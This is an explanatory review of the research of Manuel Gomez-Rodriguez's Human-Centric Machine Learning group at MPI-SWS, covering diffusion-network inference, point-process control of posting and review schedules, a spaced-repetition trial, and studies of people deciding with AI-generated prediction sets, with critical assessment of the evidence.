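# Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez's Human-Centric Machine Learning group at MPI-SWS: aims, methods and evidence

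## The group, its origins in information diffusion and its aims

The Human-Centric Machine Learning group is a small research team at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. Its head, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, studied telecommunications engineering in Madrid and received a doctorate in electrical engineering from Stanford in 2013. After sixteen months at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he joined MPI-SWS in November 2014 in a tenure-track post. According to his MPI-SWS curriculum vitae, he has held his current faculty position since March 2021.

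The group uses "human-centric machine learning" to mean machine learning (programs that learn patterns from data) that evaluates, supports and improves human decisions and accounts for how people react to it. The group began with a different subject and name. In *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, published in the journal PNAS, Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) gave their Kaiserslautern affiliation as the "Networks Learning Group". That name suited the early work, much of which was about how things spread through networks. When Gomez-Rodriguez won his first large European grant in 2020, the Saarland Informatics Campus announced it in *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Starting Grant* and used the new name, calling him head of the "MPI-SWS Human-Centric Machine Learning group".

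### Recovering a hidden network from timestamps

That line of work is older than the group. An archive of the web records when each site mentioned a story, but usually not where the site got it, because bloggers often don't cite a source. Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010), in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence*, asked whether the times alone are enough to work out who copies from whom.

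Suppose site A runs a story at 9:00, B at 10:00 and C at 10:30. C may have taken it from A or from B, and one story isn't enough to tell which. But if C follows B within the hour on fifty other stories, many of which A never ran, a link from B to C is the better explanation.

Their algorithm, NetInf, assumes that a site passes a story along a link with some small probability, and that a copy becomes less likely as the delay Δ grows, for instance in proportion to e^(−Δ/α), where α sets the typical delay. In this model, each site gets a given story from only one other site, so the path of a story is a tree. Many trees usually fit the same set of times, and NetInf keeps only the most probable one. It can find this tree easily by picking the most likely earlier source for each site separately, because a story can only pass from an earlier site to a later one and so cannot form a loop. The model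 also includes a small probability that a story reaches a site from outside the network, such as from television.

Finding the best network of a given size is NP-hard, so an exact search is infeasible for large cases. NetInf instead starts with no links and adds them one at a time, always choosing the link that most increases the probability of all the observed times. Because each new link helps less the more links there already are, this method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable score. In one simulation it reached at least 97 per cent.

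The evidence that NetInf finds real links comes mainly from simulated networks, where the researchers knew the true links. On three networks of 1,024 nodes with different structures, its break-even point, where precision (the share of inferred links that were real) equals recall (the share of real links that were found), was about 0.98. A simple baseline that scored each link on its own reached between 0.4 and 0.5. These tests were favourable in one respect, because the researchers generated stories until 99 per cent of the links had carried at least one. When the stories covered only half of the links, NetInf's break-even point fell to between 0.31 and 0.37 on the same kinds of network. The method is not at fault, because a link that never carries a story leaves no trace in the data.

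Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues then applied NetInf to 170 million blog posts and news articles from one year. The resulting map of the top 1,000 sites has a small core of media sites that pass news to the rest of the web. News sites spread stories faster than blogs, and blogs discussed them for longer. A link on the map means that one site regularly repeats stories soon after another does, but two sites that both follow a third source outside the data could produce the same pattern. The method also assumes that the network stays fixed, which is a simplification over a whole year.

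### From predicting events to steering them

In his *Research Statement* (2019), Gomez-Rodriguez wrote that only after he joined MPI-SWS did he start to see this work as a special case of something more general, the temporal point process. A temporal point process is a random model of when events happen in continuous time. The events can be posts, shares, study sessions or anything else with a timestamp. Its central quantity is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. Write N(t) for the number of events up to time t, and dN(t) for the number in the next instant, of length dt, which is either 0 or 1. Then

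E[dN(t)] = u(t)dt,

where E stands for the expected value, given what has happened so far, and u(t) is the intensity. If somebody posts with an intensity of two posts an hour, the expected number of posts in the next minute is 2 × 1/60, or about 0.03.

The intensity can depend on past activity. It is often the sum of a base rate, which represents what people post on their own initiative, and a term that jumps with every post and then fades, which represents the replies and shares that the post sets off. Researchers can fit this formula to records of past activity to forecast future activity. They can also treat a user's intensity as something to choose and ask which choice would bring about a desired result, which is a control problem.

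Zarezade, Upadhyay and colleagues (2016), in *RedQueen*, did this for the question of when to post on a social network. They measured a user's visibility by r, the number of other people's stories that sit above the user's latest post in a follower's feed. With the newest stories on top, each post by somebody else raises r by one, and each post by the user returns it to zero. The user would like r to stay low without having to post all day, so the researchers put a cost on both: ½s·r² for sinking in the feed and ½q·u² for posting at a high rate, where the weights s and q say how much each matters. The intensity that minimises the expected total cost is

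u*(t) = √(s/q) · r(t).

The derivation uses the expected future cost, J. A post takes the user from r to 0 and so reduces this cost by J(r) − J(0). The best intensity is this reduction divided by q, and since J rises linearly with r, so does the intensity.

Say √(s/q) is 0.5 per hour. Just after the user posts, r and the intensity are both 0. Once two other stories have come in, the intensity is one post an hour, so the average wait is an hour if nobody else posts. With six stories above the user's post, the intensity is three posts an hour and the average wait drops to twenty minutes. The algorithm doesn't need to forecast the feed, because it draws a random waiting time each time somebody else posts, and the user posts when the first of these waits ends.

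To test the rule, the researchers took Twitter records from July and August 2009, picked 2,000 users at random and rebuilt their followers' feeds. They had the algorithm, RedQueen, place about as many posts as each user had really written. On average, the simulated posts' position in the feed was 0.28 times that of the real ones (lower is nearer the top), and they spent 3.5 times as long at the top. RedQueen's advantage over an earlier algorithm was less consistent. In simulations with four followers or fewer, its posts spent about 18 per cent less time at the top than the earlier algorithm's, although their average position was better.

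Zarezade and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying old data, so nobody posted on its advice. They chose feed position as their measure partly because a replay can show it, whereas likes and shares also depend on a post's wording and author. The test therefore supports the claim that the schedule keeps posts higher in the feed, but leaves open whether more people read them. It also assumes that feeds show the newest posts first and that only one user follows the schedule. If everyone followed it, their posts would push one another down.

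The researchers acknowledged this gap in *Steering Social Activity* (2018), which extended the method from one user to a whole network. They wrote that a test with actual interventions would be very interesting, and they suggested human learning as a possible next use. Tabibian and colleagues took up that suggestion and used the same mathematics to decide when a learner should review a word.

### The turn to human decisions

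Meanwhile Gomez-Rodriguez was working with Krishna Gummadi, who leads another group at MPI-SWS, on programs that make decisions about people. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed calling a classifier unfair if its error rates differ between social groups, and named this "disparate mistreatment". In their toy example, a program decides which of six pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. It stops all three men and two of the three women. The woman it does not stop is armed, so it misses half of the armed women and none of the armed men. The researchers trained classifiers under a constraint that keeps such gaps small, often with little loss of accuracy. The definition can be applied only when somebody can establish the right answer afterwards, and Zafar and colleagues noted that this is often impossible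 for past hiring or lending decisions.

The program in that example makes decisions without human involvement. By October 2019, Gomez-Rodriguez had come to see this as the problem with the field as a whole. He wrote that human and algorithmic decisions influence each other in most social and technical systems, yet researchers had mostly developed machine learning "for full automation". He traced four shortcomings to this and planned his research around working on each.

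Models don't account for the feedback between their own decisions and people's. For example, a bank that lends on a model's advice learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, and then uses that data for its next model. Models also fail to defer to people. A model that must make every decision will make some of them worse than a human expert would, so Gomez-Rodriguez proposed training models to handle a given fraction of the cases and leave the rest to people. He had in mind medical diagnosis, where many doctors handle separate cases, and semi-autonomous driving, where a single driver and the machine share a series of decisions, each of which affects the next.

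People may also change their behavior strategically once they know how they are judged. If a bank discloses that it looks at credit card debt, a customer may avoid such debt altogether. Gomez-Rodriguez wanted to model this as a game in which the bank announces its rule first and applicants respond, and to look for rules under which applicants' efforts also improve their finances. The remaining complaint was that models offer no actionable insight, when a refused applicant should be able to find out what would have changed the bank's decision.

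This diagnosis is rather sweeping. The statement supports it with a list of failures that people have blamed on machine learning, from discrimination to car accidents, and with a study in which models did worse than experts on some cases. Full automation may well have contributed to those failures, but so may poor data or careless testing, and the statement does not separate these causes. The plan is much more concrete. Gomez-Rodriguez could point to preprints from that same year as a starting point for three of the four problems, though he had none yet for actionable insight.

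The old subject and the new one overlapped for some time. In the winter of 2018–19, he and Gummadi taught Saarland University's course *Human-Centered Machine Learning* (2018). The first half covered fairness and interpretability, and the second was meant to cover methods to "understand, predict and enhance human decision making". The slides for the second half, MPI-SWS's *Introduction to Temporal Point Processes (I)*, list five lectures on fundamentals (point processes, optimal control and reinforcement learning) and five on applications such as viral marketing and human learning.

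In December 2019 Gomez-Rodriguez co-organised two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The *Workshop on Human-Centric Machine Learning* had speakers from law and ethics as well as computer science, and Gummadi gave the first invited talk. The organisers of the other workshop, *Learning with Temporal Point Processes*, predicted that point processes would "play a major role" in human-centred machine learning because human and algorithmic decisions are events at irregular times. This looks wrong so far for the group itself, since none of the 2026 papers in the news on Gomez-Rodriguez's homepage mentions point processes in its title. Judging by their titles, those papers are mostly about people who decide with AI assistance and about how providers run and price language models.

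### Two European grants and what they promised

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers on behalf of the European Union, has paid for much of this shift. Its Starting Grant for the HumanML project was 1.49 million euros, and fewer than 14 per cent of applicants in that round succeeded. The grant period was 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2025, according to GSI's project record, *Human-Centric Machine Learning* (2021).

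The HumanML proposal closely follows the 2019 statement. According to *A more human approach to machine learning*, on the EU's project database CORDIS, the new models would account for the feedback loop, learn to operate under different levels of automation, anticipate strategic reactions and provide actionable insights. The proposal also included observational and interventional experiments, along with realistic simulations, in areas as different as credit scoring, online content moderation, predictions of who will reoffend, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. These commitments are the easiest part of the proposal to check. The work on posting times had lacked interventional experiments, in which researchers change something and watch what people do.

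At the end of 2024, Gomez-Rodriguez won a second ERC award, a Consolidator Grant for a project called COUNTERFACT. According to the MPI-SWS announcement *Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez awarded ERC Consolidator Grant*, the grant was worth about 2 million euros over five years, and the project was to start directly after HumanML.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular past case had something been different. For example, a driver who took the motorway, got stuck behind an accident and missed her train might ask whether she would have caught it on the country road. A forecast made that morning would have averaged over ordinary days, but her question is about this one day, so anything she has since learned about it, such as that the country road was clear, counts towards the answer. No record can show what would have happened on the road she didn't take, so the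 answer always depends partly on a model of how traffic works.

Questions of this kind, like that of the refused loan applicant in the 2019 statement, are at the centre of COUNTERFACT. CORDIS's *Advancing decision support with counterfactual reasoning* describes how the project would use them. Decision support systems, which help a person decide but leave the final choice to that person, would reason about what their users would have done with different advice, and so anticipate how people take advice into account. Other methods would identify alternatives to a person's past decisions that would have led to better outcomes. The project would also use similarities between decision problems to reduce the data and computation required, and would test the results in large studies with laypeople and experts.

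The boldest claim in the proposal, much stronger than anything in HumanML, is that it will produce systems that "can only increase and never decrease the average quality of human decisions". Ordinary decision support can make people's decisions worse, for example when they follow bad advice. To rule this out, a designer has to know something about how people will respond to the system before they use it. Because the claim is about average quality, a system could meet it and still lead some people into mistakes that they would not have made alone.

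### Links to the ELLIS network

Gomez-Rodriguez has also been a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, since 2019. ELLIS's *Manuel Gomez Rodriguez* says his areas include bias and fairness, explainable AI and human–AI interaction. He is a member of the network's programme on human-centric machine learning, and the NeurIPS workshop of that name was part of the programme. ELLIS's *Human-centric Machine Learning* dates the programme to 9 January 2019 and gives its mission as transparent, accountable and fair algorithmic decisions that are open to legal and technical certification, which is more regulatory in tone than the group's mission. The programme's directors are Nuria Oliver, Plamen Angelov and Adrian Weller, who all organised the 2019 workshop with him.

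Oliver also directs the foundation behind ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain where Gomez-Rodriguez is an associate scientist. The institute's page on him lists one publication under this affiliation, a 2025 workshop paper with Oliver, Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez and others on how people and AI can do better together in matching tasks.

The programme met in Alicante in May 2026. According to ELLIS's *Towards Human-Centered AI* (2026), the participants agreed that "human-in-the-loop", the idea of keeping a person involved in an automated process, is "no longer sufficient". They wanted to treat people and AI systems together as infrastructure, and to hold it accountable at the level of institutions and collective behaviour. Arnaiz-Rodríguez spoke there about designing safe human–AI collaboration; the report does not mention Gomez-Rodriguez. Some of his plans extend beyond the single user,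 notably the work on how applicants respond to a published rule. But COUNTERFACT is mainly about whether one person decides better with a machine's help, and its proposal does not discuss institutions.

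## Spaced repetition: observational data, then a randomized trial

Spaced repetition is the practice of reviewing material at intervals that make it last in memory. Flashcard programs have long set these intervals by rule of thumb. SM-2, an algorithm from the 1987 program SuperMemo, multiplies a card's interval after each review by a number that reflects how easy the learner has found the card. Schill (2026) points out in *Interpretable Memory Models for Spaced Repetition* that SM-2 does this without predicting whether the learner will remember. Tabibian and colleagues instead set out to derive the schedule from a model of memory and a statement of what the learner wants.

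### A model of forgetting

In their main model, the probability that a learner recalls a word at time t is

m(t) = exp(−n(t)·(t − t_r)),

where t_r is the time of the last review and n(t) is the forgetting rate. Recall is certain just after a review and then decays, faster if n is large. Every review is also a test, and its result changes n. A success multiplies n by 1 − α and a failure multiplies it by 1 + β. Harder words start with a higher n. The researchers estimated all these numbers from records of learners' answers.

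To illustrate with invented numbers, if n is 0.1 a day, recall after five days is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. If the learner then gets the word right in a review, and this halves n to 0.05, recall five days after the review is about 0.78. If the learner gets it wrong, and this doubles n to 0.2, recall after the same interval is about 0.37.

One weakness of the model is that α and β are constant, so two successes a minute apart lower the forgetting rate as much as two successes a week apart. Laboratory studies, however, have found that cramming does little for long-term memory. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but kept the constants because the derivation becomes very hard without them, and because letting them vary didn't improve predictions on their data.

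### From the model to a review schedule

The schedule itself is a review intensity u(t), here in reviews per day. The researchers gave each moment a cost of

½(1 − m)² + ½q·u².

The first part grows as the word slips from memory and the second as the learner reviews more often, while q sets how much reviewing counts against forgetting. The intensity that minimises the expected total cost is

u*(t) = (1 − m(t))/√q.

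They called the resulting algorithm MEMORIZE. With q = 1, the learner in the illustration should review at an intensity of about 0.39 reviews a day five days after the first review, and about 0.22 a day five days after the successful review. Raising q to 4 halves both figures.

The reasoning resembles that behind RedQueen, the group's earlier algorithm for timing social media posts. A review lowers the expected future cost because it brings recall back to 1. It also changes the forgetting rate, lowering it with probability m and raising it with probability 1 − m. If D is the overall reduction in expected future cost, the best intensity is u = D/q, as with RedQueen.

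D depends on how the learner will review later, and those later reviews also follow the best schedule. Optimal control handles this circularity by solving one equation for present and future costs together. The solution is D = √q·(1 − m), which gives the rule above. At that value, the net benefit of reviewing exactly offsets the cost of forgetting at each moment, so the expected future cost stays level between reviews. The forgetting rate n does not appear in the formula, so two words with the same recall probability get the same intensity, although the one with the higher n will need another review sooner.

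I would expect the best intensity to decrease near the end of the study period, when a review has little time left to help, but the formula doesn't include such a decrease.

The rule can stay the same throughout the period because the researchers add a penalty on the learner's state at the end and are free to choose its form. Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2020) adapted the proof in *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember* and wrote out the expected future cost in full. In their solution, this cost falls as the forgetting rate n rises, because the coefficient of log n is 1/log((1 − α)/(1 + β)), which is negative. A learner would want the cost to rise with the forgetting rate. Because the proof shows that the rule is optimal for a rather odd objective, the case for using the rule has to come from data.

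### Two weeks of Duolingo records

The language-learning platform Duolingo suggests when to review, but its users often come back earlier or later, so some happen to follow a schedule close to MEMORIZE. Tabibian and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, comparing groups that differed by circumstance rather than by researchers' assignment. Their data covered about 12 million study sessions and 5.3 million user-word pairs over two weeks.

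The researchers compared MEMORIZE with two other schedules. A uniform schedule keeps the review rate constant, and a threshold schedule increases it once predicted recall falls to a set level. For each user–word pair, they set the last review aside as a test and calculated how likely the times of the earlier reviews were under each schedule. They then grouped the quarter of pairs that best matched each schedule, dropping any pair that qualified for more than one group.

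The outcome was the "empirical forgetting rate", which is −log(recall at the last review) divided by the time since the previous review. If a user correctly answered 80 per cent of the sentences containing a word after a four-day gap, the rate is about 0.056 a day. Among pairs with the same number of reviews over a similar period, those in the MEMORIZE group generally had lower forgetting rates than those in the other two groups. An earlier version, *Optimizing Human Learning* (2017), found the same advantage among pairs with the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

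To check whether people who space their reviews well are simply better learners, Tabibian and colleagues compared review sequences within each of 322 learners who had at least 70 suitable sequences. On average, the same person forgot words more slowly when the review times were closer to MEMORIZE's schedule, so fixed differences between people can't be the whole explanation. A separate check found no sign that the MEMORIZE group had easier words. But a learner may still pay more attention to some words than others, which the records don't measure.

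The comparison was also fairly easy to win, since neither alternative was Duolingo's own algorithm. Two weeks of data cannot show what people remember after months. The researchers suggested a large experiment comparing their method with schedules already in use.

Michael Mozer, Melody Wiseheart and Timothy Novikoff raised a more basic objection in *Artificial intelligence to support human instruction* (2019), published in the same issue of PNAS. They argued that learners put on the schedule might not do best. Duolingo's users chose when to study, presumably when they were free and willing to concentrate, and being scheduled to study at other times might not work as well.

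### A trial in a driving-test app

The group followed up with a randomized trial, reported in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize* (Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues, 2021). The trial ran from December 2019 to July 2020 with about 50,700 adults in Germany who were preparing for the written driving test using an app with about 1,900 questions.

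The trial didn't put anybody on MEMORIZE's timetable. In a blog post, *Machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more effectively*, the researchers explained that people are unlikely to open an app at exactly the best moment. Their new algorithm, SELECT, leaves the timing to the learner and chooses the questions. Much the same mathematics gives the probability of including a question in a session:

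p = (1 − m)/√q, with q at least 1.

In practice, the app showed new questions first, starting with the easiest, then previously seen questions in order of p. Learners stopped when they liked. The value of q does not affect the order of the previously seen questions, and any other rule that puts the lowest predicted recall first would give the same order. The trial therefore tested whether it helps to review the most nearly forgotten questions first, as predicted by a fitted memory model. It did not test the exact formula, and its results cannot settle the objection about when people should study.

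The app randomly assigned learners to SELECT (10,151 people), to a "difficulty" group (34,029) that cycled through the questions from easiest to hardest, or to a group that got random questions (13,600). These figures add up to more than the total of 50,700 learners, probably because some people reinstalled the app and were assigned to a second group. The app had used the difficulty rule before the trial, so the difficulty group is the more useful comparison.

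In the abstract, Upadhyay and colleagues report that learners with SELECT remembered the content about 69 per cent longer, which, according to the blog post, is relative to the difficulty group. In the main text, however, they report a half-life (the time until recall falls to 50 per cent) about 92 per cent longer than the random group's and only 40 per cent longer than the difficulty group's.

The 40 per cent figure is almost certainly a mistake. Half-life is inversely proportional to the forgetting rate, and the researchers put the SELECT group's median forgetting rate 48 per cent below the random group's and 40 per cent below the difficulty group's. Its half-life should therefore be 92 per cent longer than the random group's (1/0.52 = 1.92) and 67 per cent longer than the difficulty group's (1/0.60 = 1.67). The preprint has these same two percentages, and rounding could explain why the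 abstract has 69 per cent instead of 67.

The figure may not measure memory alone. A learner's answer at the last review of a question is either right or wrong, so the researchers entered recall as 0.99 for right and 0.01 for wrong. A right answer after two days then gives a forgetting rate of 0.005 a day, and a right answer after four days gives half that, although both learners remembered. If most answers in both groups were right, the difference between the medians mainly reflects how long the learners had gone without a review. SELECT favours questions that have not been reviewed for a long time, so this would tend to exaggerate its benefit. Remembering over a longer gap is still a sign of better memory, but it doesn't establish that the half-life was 69 per cent longer.

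The difference was smaller when the researchers used a regression to adjust for review time. At the median review time, the difficulty group's forgetting rate was about 9 to 35 per cent higher than SELECT's, depending on the number of reviews. If SELECT's half-life were 69 per cent longer, the difficulty group's rate would be 69 per cent higher.

The researchers excluded from the comparison 6,774 people who had reinstalled the app and changed groups, or had used several devices. They also excluded 32,445 who used it for less than two days, because they reasoned that no algorithm would help people who were cramming. That left 11,481 learners, of whom 1,564 had used SELECT.

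SELECT's users were more likely than the others to quit in those first two days, so the second exclusion could bias the comparison. In the preprint, Upadhyay and colleagues put the overall losses at about 78 per cent for SELECT, 73 per cent for the difficulty group and 74 per cent for the random group. The published group sizes imply larger losses of 85 per cent for SELECT, 78 per cent for the difficulty group and 83 per cent for the random group.

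This was partly because SELECT's calculations at first made the app crash for some users. Crashes that hit people at random would barely bias the comparison. But if SELECT discouraged weaker or less patient learners, those who stayed would have remembered more under any algorithm. The published results don't separate these explanations. Analyzing everyone in their original group, perhaps with a test at a fixed date, would have avoided the problem.

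Comparing questions with equal numbers of reviews creates another imbalance, which may work against SELECT. SELECT returns to questions that a learner is likely to have forgotten, so those it has shown five times may be unusually hard for that learner. The statistical tests also compared individual learner–question pairs, many from the same person, so the results are less certain than they would be if the pairs were independent.

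Unlike the Duolingo records, the trial still offers evidence from users who were randomly assigned an algorithm at the start. It makes a benefit from SELECT plausible, though the size of that benefit remains uncertain. Most of the effect on engagement was not specific to SELECT. Users in the SELECT group were 50.6 per cent more likely than those in the random group to return within four to seven days, while users in the difficulty group were 47.6 per cent more likely to do so.

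### How later schedulers compare

No trial has compared MEMORIZE with today's leading schedulers. Schill says practical obstacles have kept researchers from comparing the best algorithms on real users.

The best-known newer algorithm is FSRS, which the flashcard program Anki offers. It grew out of *A Stochastic Shortest Path Algorithm* (2022), by Junyao Ye and colleagues. Their scheduler looks for the series of reviews that brings a memory to a target stability, or resistance to forgetting, with the least effort. MEMORIZE instead weighs recall against effort at every moment, without a target. Ye and colleagues reported a 12.6 per cent improvement over earlier methods, and the language app MaiMemo adopted their scheduler.

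FSRS also models memory in more detail than MEMORIZE, which tracks a single forgetting rate. According to Schill, FSRS-7, the current version, has 34 fitted weights and tracks a difficulty and two kinds of stability for each card. *Memdora* (2026) reports that FSRS predicts recall with significantly lower error than SM-2, the basis of Anki's older scheduler.

Better predictions don't necessarily make a better schedule. The FSRS project's *SRS Benchmark* ranks algorithms by how well they predict recall in the records of Anki users. Schill objects that these records cover only the intervals that existing schedulers chose, while a new scheduler may need quite different ones. A model that predicts recall well at the recorded intervals can do badly at the new ones. Schill's own model, with seven weights, came within about 1 per cent of FSRS-7 on a standard measure of prediction error, so accuracy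 alone barely distinguishes the two models.

Anki's FSRS scheduling is close to the threshold schedule that did worse than MEMORIZE in the Duolingo data. Anki brings a card back when its predicted recall falls to a level the user sets, and *The History of FSRS for Anki* describes a feature that suggests a level to keep the workload low. But the Duolingo comparison used a different memory model, so its result may not apply to Anki.

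The only direct comparisons are simulations. In *DRL-SRS*, Xiao and Wang (2024) trained a scheduler by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They tested it against several others, including MEMORIZE and Anki's scheduler. It had the highest average recall in all three simulated environments, at 0.92, 0.942 and 0.372. The range shows how much the results depend on the simulated memory. The new scheduler also had an advantage because it was trained to maximise recall, whereas MEMORIZE balances recall against the number of reviews.

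Gomez-Rodriguez's group had itself tried reinforcement learning before the PNAS paper came out. Upadhyay, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2018) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning of Marked Temporal Point Processes* that researchers using optimal control must choose objectives that keep the mathematics tractable, which often rules out more meaningful ones. Their neural network did about as well as optimal control on simple problems and could handle objectives that optimal control could not.

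A more meaningful objective might include the time each review takes. MEMORIZE penalizes every review equally, but a failed one usually takes longer because the learner searches for the answer and then has to study it. Eglington and Pavlik (2020), in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, simulated students who had 22 minutes to practise word pairs and took a test three days later. The best policy was to practise the pair whose predicted recall was closest to, but below, 94 per cent, long before the student was about to forget it. In their experiment with real learners, people recalled up to 40 per cent more items when they practised on the schedule the model judged best.

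SELECT does nearly the reverse. Among questions already seen, it starts with those the learner is least likely to know. Upadhyay and colleagues compared learners after equal numbers of reviews, not equal minutes of study, so the trial cannot show whether this order is a good use of a learner's time.

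## Experiments with people who decide with AI support

An AI that recommends a single answer helps only if the person can tell when to trust it. Someone who always follows the advice does as well as the AI, and someone who overrules it when it is right does worse. Neither achieves complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

The group's first solution, learning under triage, spares people that judgement by dividing the cases between them and a model, as Gomez-Rodriguez had proposed in 2019. In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved that the best division sends a case to a person if the model's expected error exceeds the person's by more than a threshold, which depends on how many cases people have time for. The model should train only on the cases it will keep. In a small simulation, a model trained to handle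 every case had an average loss of 0.0053. Handing its worst cases to simulated experts cut the loss to 0.0020, and retraining the model on the remaining cases cut it to 0.0009.

The method made fewer errors than four alternatives on 24,783 tweets and 10,000 galaxy images. It did best when it could leave up to 80 per cent of the tweets and 60 per cent of the galaxies to people, so it might not save much work. The test also favoured people, because the researchers treated the most common human label as the truth. They used labels that people had already given, so nobody worked alongside the model. Under triage, each case goes to either the model or a person, so no decision draws on both.

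### Choosing from a prediction set

The group's second solution does combine them, using prediction sets. Instead of giving a single answer, the AI rules out unlikely answers and offers a short list of the rest, called a prediction set. In the group's systems, the person must choose from this list, without having to judge how far to trust the AI.

The group builds these lists by conformal prediction. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, gives each category a score between 0 and 1. The researchers first run it on held-out images, which played no part in its training and whose right answers they know. For each image they write down 1 minus the score of the right answer, so a high number means that the classifier did badly. Say nine images give these numbers, in order:

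0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.90.

If the list should contain the right answer 80 per cent of the time, they take the eighth number, 0.60, because 80 per cent of (9 + 1) is 8. The list for a new image then includes every category that scores at least 0.40. If the classifier gives a new image 0.45 for dog, 0.41 for cat and 0.12 for bear, the list is dog and cat. For 90 per cent, they take the ninth number, 0.90. The minimum score drops to 0.10, so the list also includes bear.

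This works even with a poor classifier, though the lists will be long. If the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its number is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has an 80 per cent chance of being among the lowest eight. But Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that the 80 per cent is an average over many images. The lists may miss the right answer far more often for some kinds of image than for others.

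The longer the list, the more the person decides, from effectively nothing when it has one item to everything when it includes every category. Accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right answer, multiplied by the share of those lists from which the person picks it. In an invented example, long lists contain the right answer 99 per cent of the time and people then pick it 80 per cent of the time, so accuracy is about 79 per cent. If shorter lists contain it 95 per cent of the time but people then pick it 92 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to about 87 per cent.

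### The image study

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people recruited online. The participants made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 noisy photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or a clock. On their own, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the classifier 84.8 per cent. The researchers collected answers for every list their method could produce for each image, so they could compare all the settings afterwards.

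They also tried a lenient version, in which people could pick "Other" and name a category that wasn't on the list. In all the competitive settings, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list. The researchers tried to explain this with two counts from the lenient version. People gave the right answer when the list lacked it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. But the second count seems to include people who chose a wrong answer from the list, which could also have happened under the strict version. The accuracy figures clearly show the strict version's advantage, but this comparison doesn't fully explain it.

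To find the best setting with fewer answers, the researchers used a bandit algorithm, which tries different settings and learns which works best. They sped it up by assuming that a person who finds the right answer on a long list would also have found it on a shorter list that still contained it. This assumption, called counterfactual monotonicity, lets the algorithm learn about many settings from one answer. If someone correctly picks "dog" from five options, the algorithm also records a success for every shorter list with "dog" on it and a failure for every shorter list without it.

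Nobody can test this assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same image for the first time twice. The researchers instead tested a necessary condition, that people are on average more likely to succeed with shorter lists that contain the right answer. This held except on the easiest images, where people hardly ever failed. The condition should hold for every image, but the researchers had too few answers per image to check that, so they checked it for groups of images of similar difficulty. To see what happens if the assumption fails, they shuffled each image's successes and failures among the lists that contained the right answer. The setting that one version of their algorithm chose was then only 3.8 per cent less accurate than the best one.

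### The wildfire game

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to decisions that affect later ones. In their game, a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles, and the player puts out one burning tile at each step. An AI trained on 150,000 simulated games rates every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only tiles rated within ε of the best. If the ratings are 1, 0.95 and 0.7 and ε is 0.1, the player can choose between the first two tiles. The player can choose any burning tile when ε is 1, and the AI practically decides when ε is 0.

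The system also adds a small random boost to every rating except the best, because otherwise a tiny increase in ε could admit another tile in many situations at once. The boost ensures that similar values of ε give similar average results, which makes it possible to search for the best value efficiently.

The search again uses a bandit algorithm. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75, in a few games. It drops a half if its result is too far below the best one, splits each remaining interval in two, and tries the new midpoints in four times as many games each. The margin for dropping an interval shrinks as the intervals do. On the recorded games, this got closer to the best value than spreading the same number of trials evenly over 100 values. But one reported run used 30,000 trials, nearly twice the number of games that people had played,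 so it must have reused some games. In a hospital, that many trial decisions, some of them at poor settings, would be a serious drawback.

In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 games. At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, players with AI support earned a cumulative reward 29.65 per cent higher than unaided players and 2.31 per cent higher than the AI alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so they lost about 30 per cent and 2 per cent fewer tiles, respectively. The forest has only 100 tiles, so the gain over the AI can't be more than about two tiles a game.

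The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and several settings beat the AI, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the researchers picked the best of many settings and measured its advantage on the same games, which tends to exaggerate the advantage when results are noisy. They report no test of that setting on a new sample. Most of the improvement over unaided players came from the AI, which was already far better than they were.

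The gain didn't depend on players seeing something the AI couldn't, since both saw the same forest in the game. Straitouri and colleagues motivate their system with cases where people do know more, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient. Hullman and colleagues argue that full automation should give the best decisions when people know nothing the model doesn't. That holds for a model that makes the best use of its information, which this one evidently didn't. With a better-trained AI, players might have nothing to add.

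Where people do have information that the AI lacks, the gain could be larger, but so could the harm. For example, an AI without access to what the patient said may remove the right option from the list. Neither the wildfire game nor the image study tests this.

### When the system makes a right answer wrong

The main objection to forced choice is that a person who would have found the right answer alone is bound to fail if it isn't on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to the automatic controls that stop a pilot from taking certain actions. But they evaluate strict and lenient lists by average accuracy, which doesn't help a patient whose doctor would have been right without the list.

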